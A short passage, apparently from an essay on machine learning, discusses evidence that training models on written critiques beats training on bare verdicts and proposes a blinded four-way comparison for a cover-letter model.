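Methods that train on comments in other ways have already passed some of the seven checks. Song and colleagues tested their models on new puzzles with only the task in the prompt, and found that replacing each critique with a bare verdict gave worse results. Liu and colleagues trained agents on customer service for a shop, using a diagnosis of each turn, and the agents also improved at customer service for an airline. Neither result shows that the method would still do well against baselines trained for much longer,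 or that it would work with a different critic.

For cover letters, a fair test would train four copies of the same model on the same requests. The first learns from the real comments, the second from comments on other applicants' letters, and the third from a teacher with only a general description of a good letter. The fourth trains with GRPO on a judge's scores. Each trains until it stops improving. People who wrote none of the comments then compare the copies' first drafts for new applicants and new kinds of job, without knowing which copy wrote them. If the second or third copy does as well as the first, the developer could have skipped commenting on each letter.
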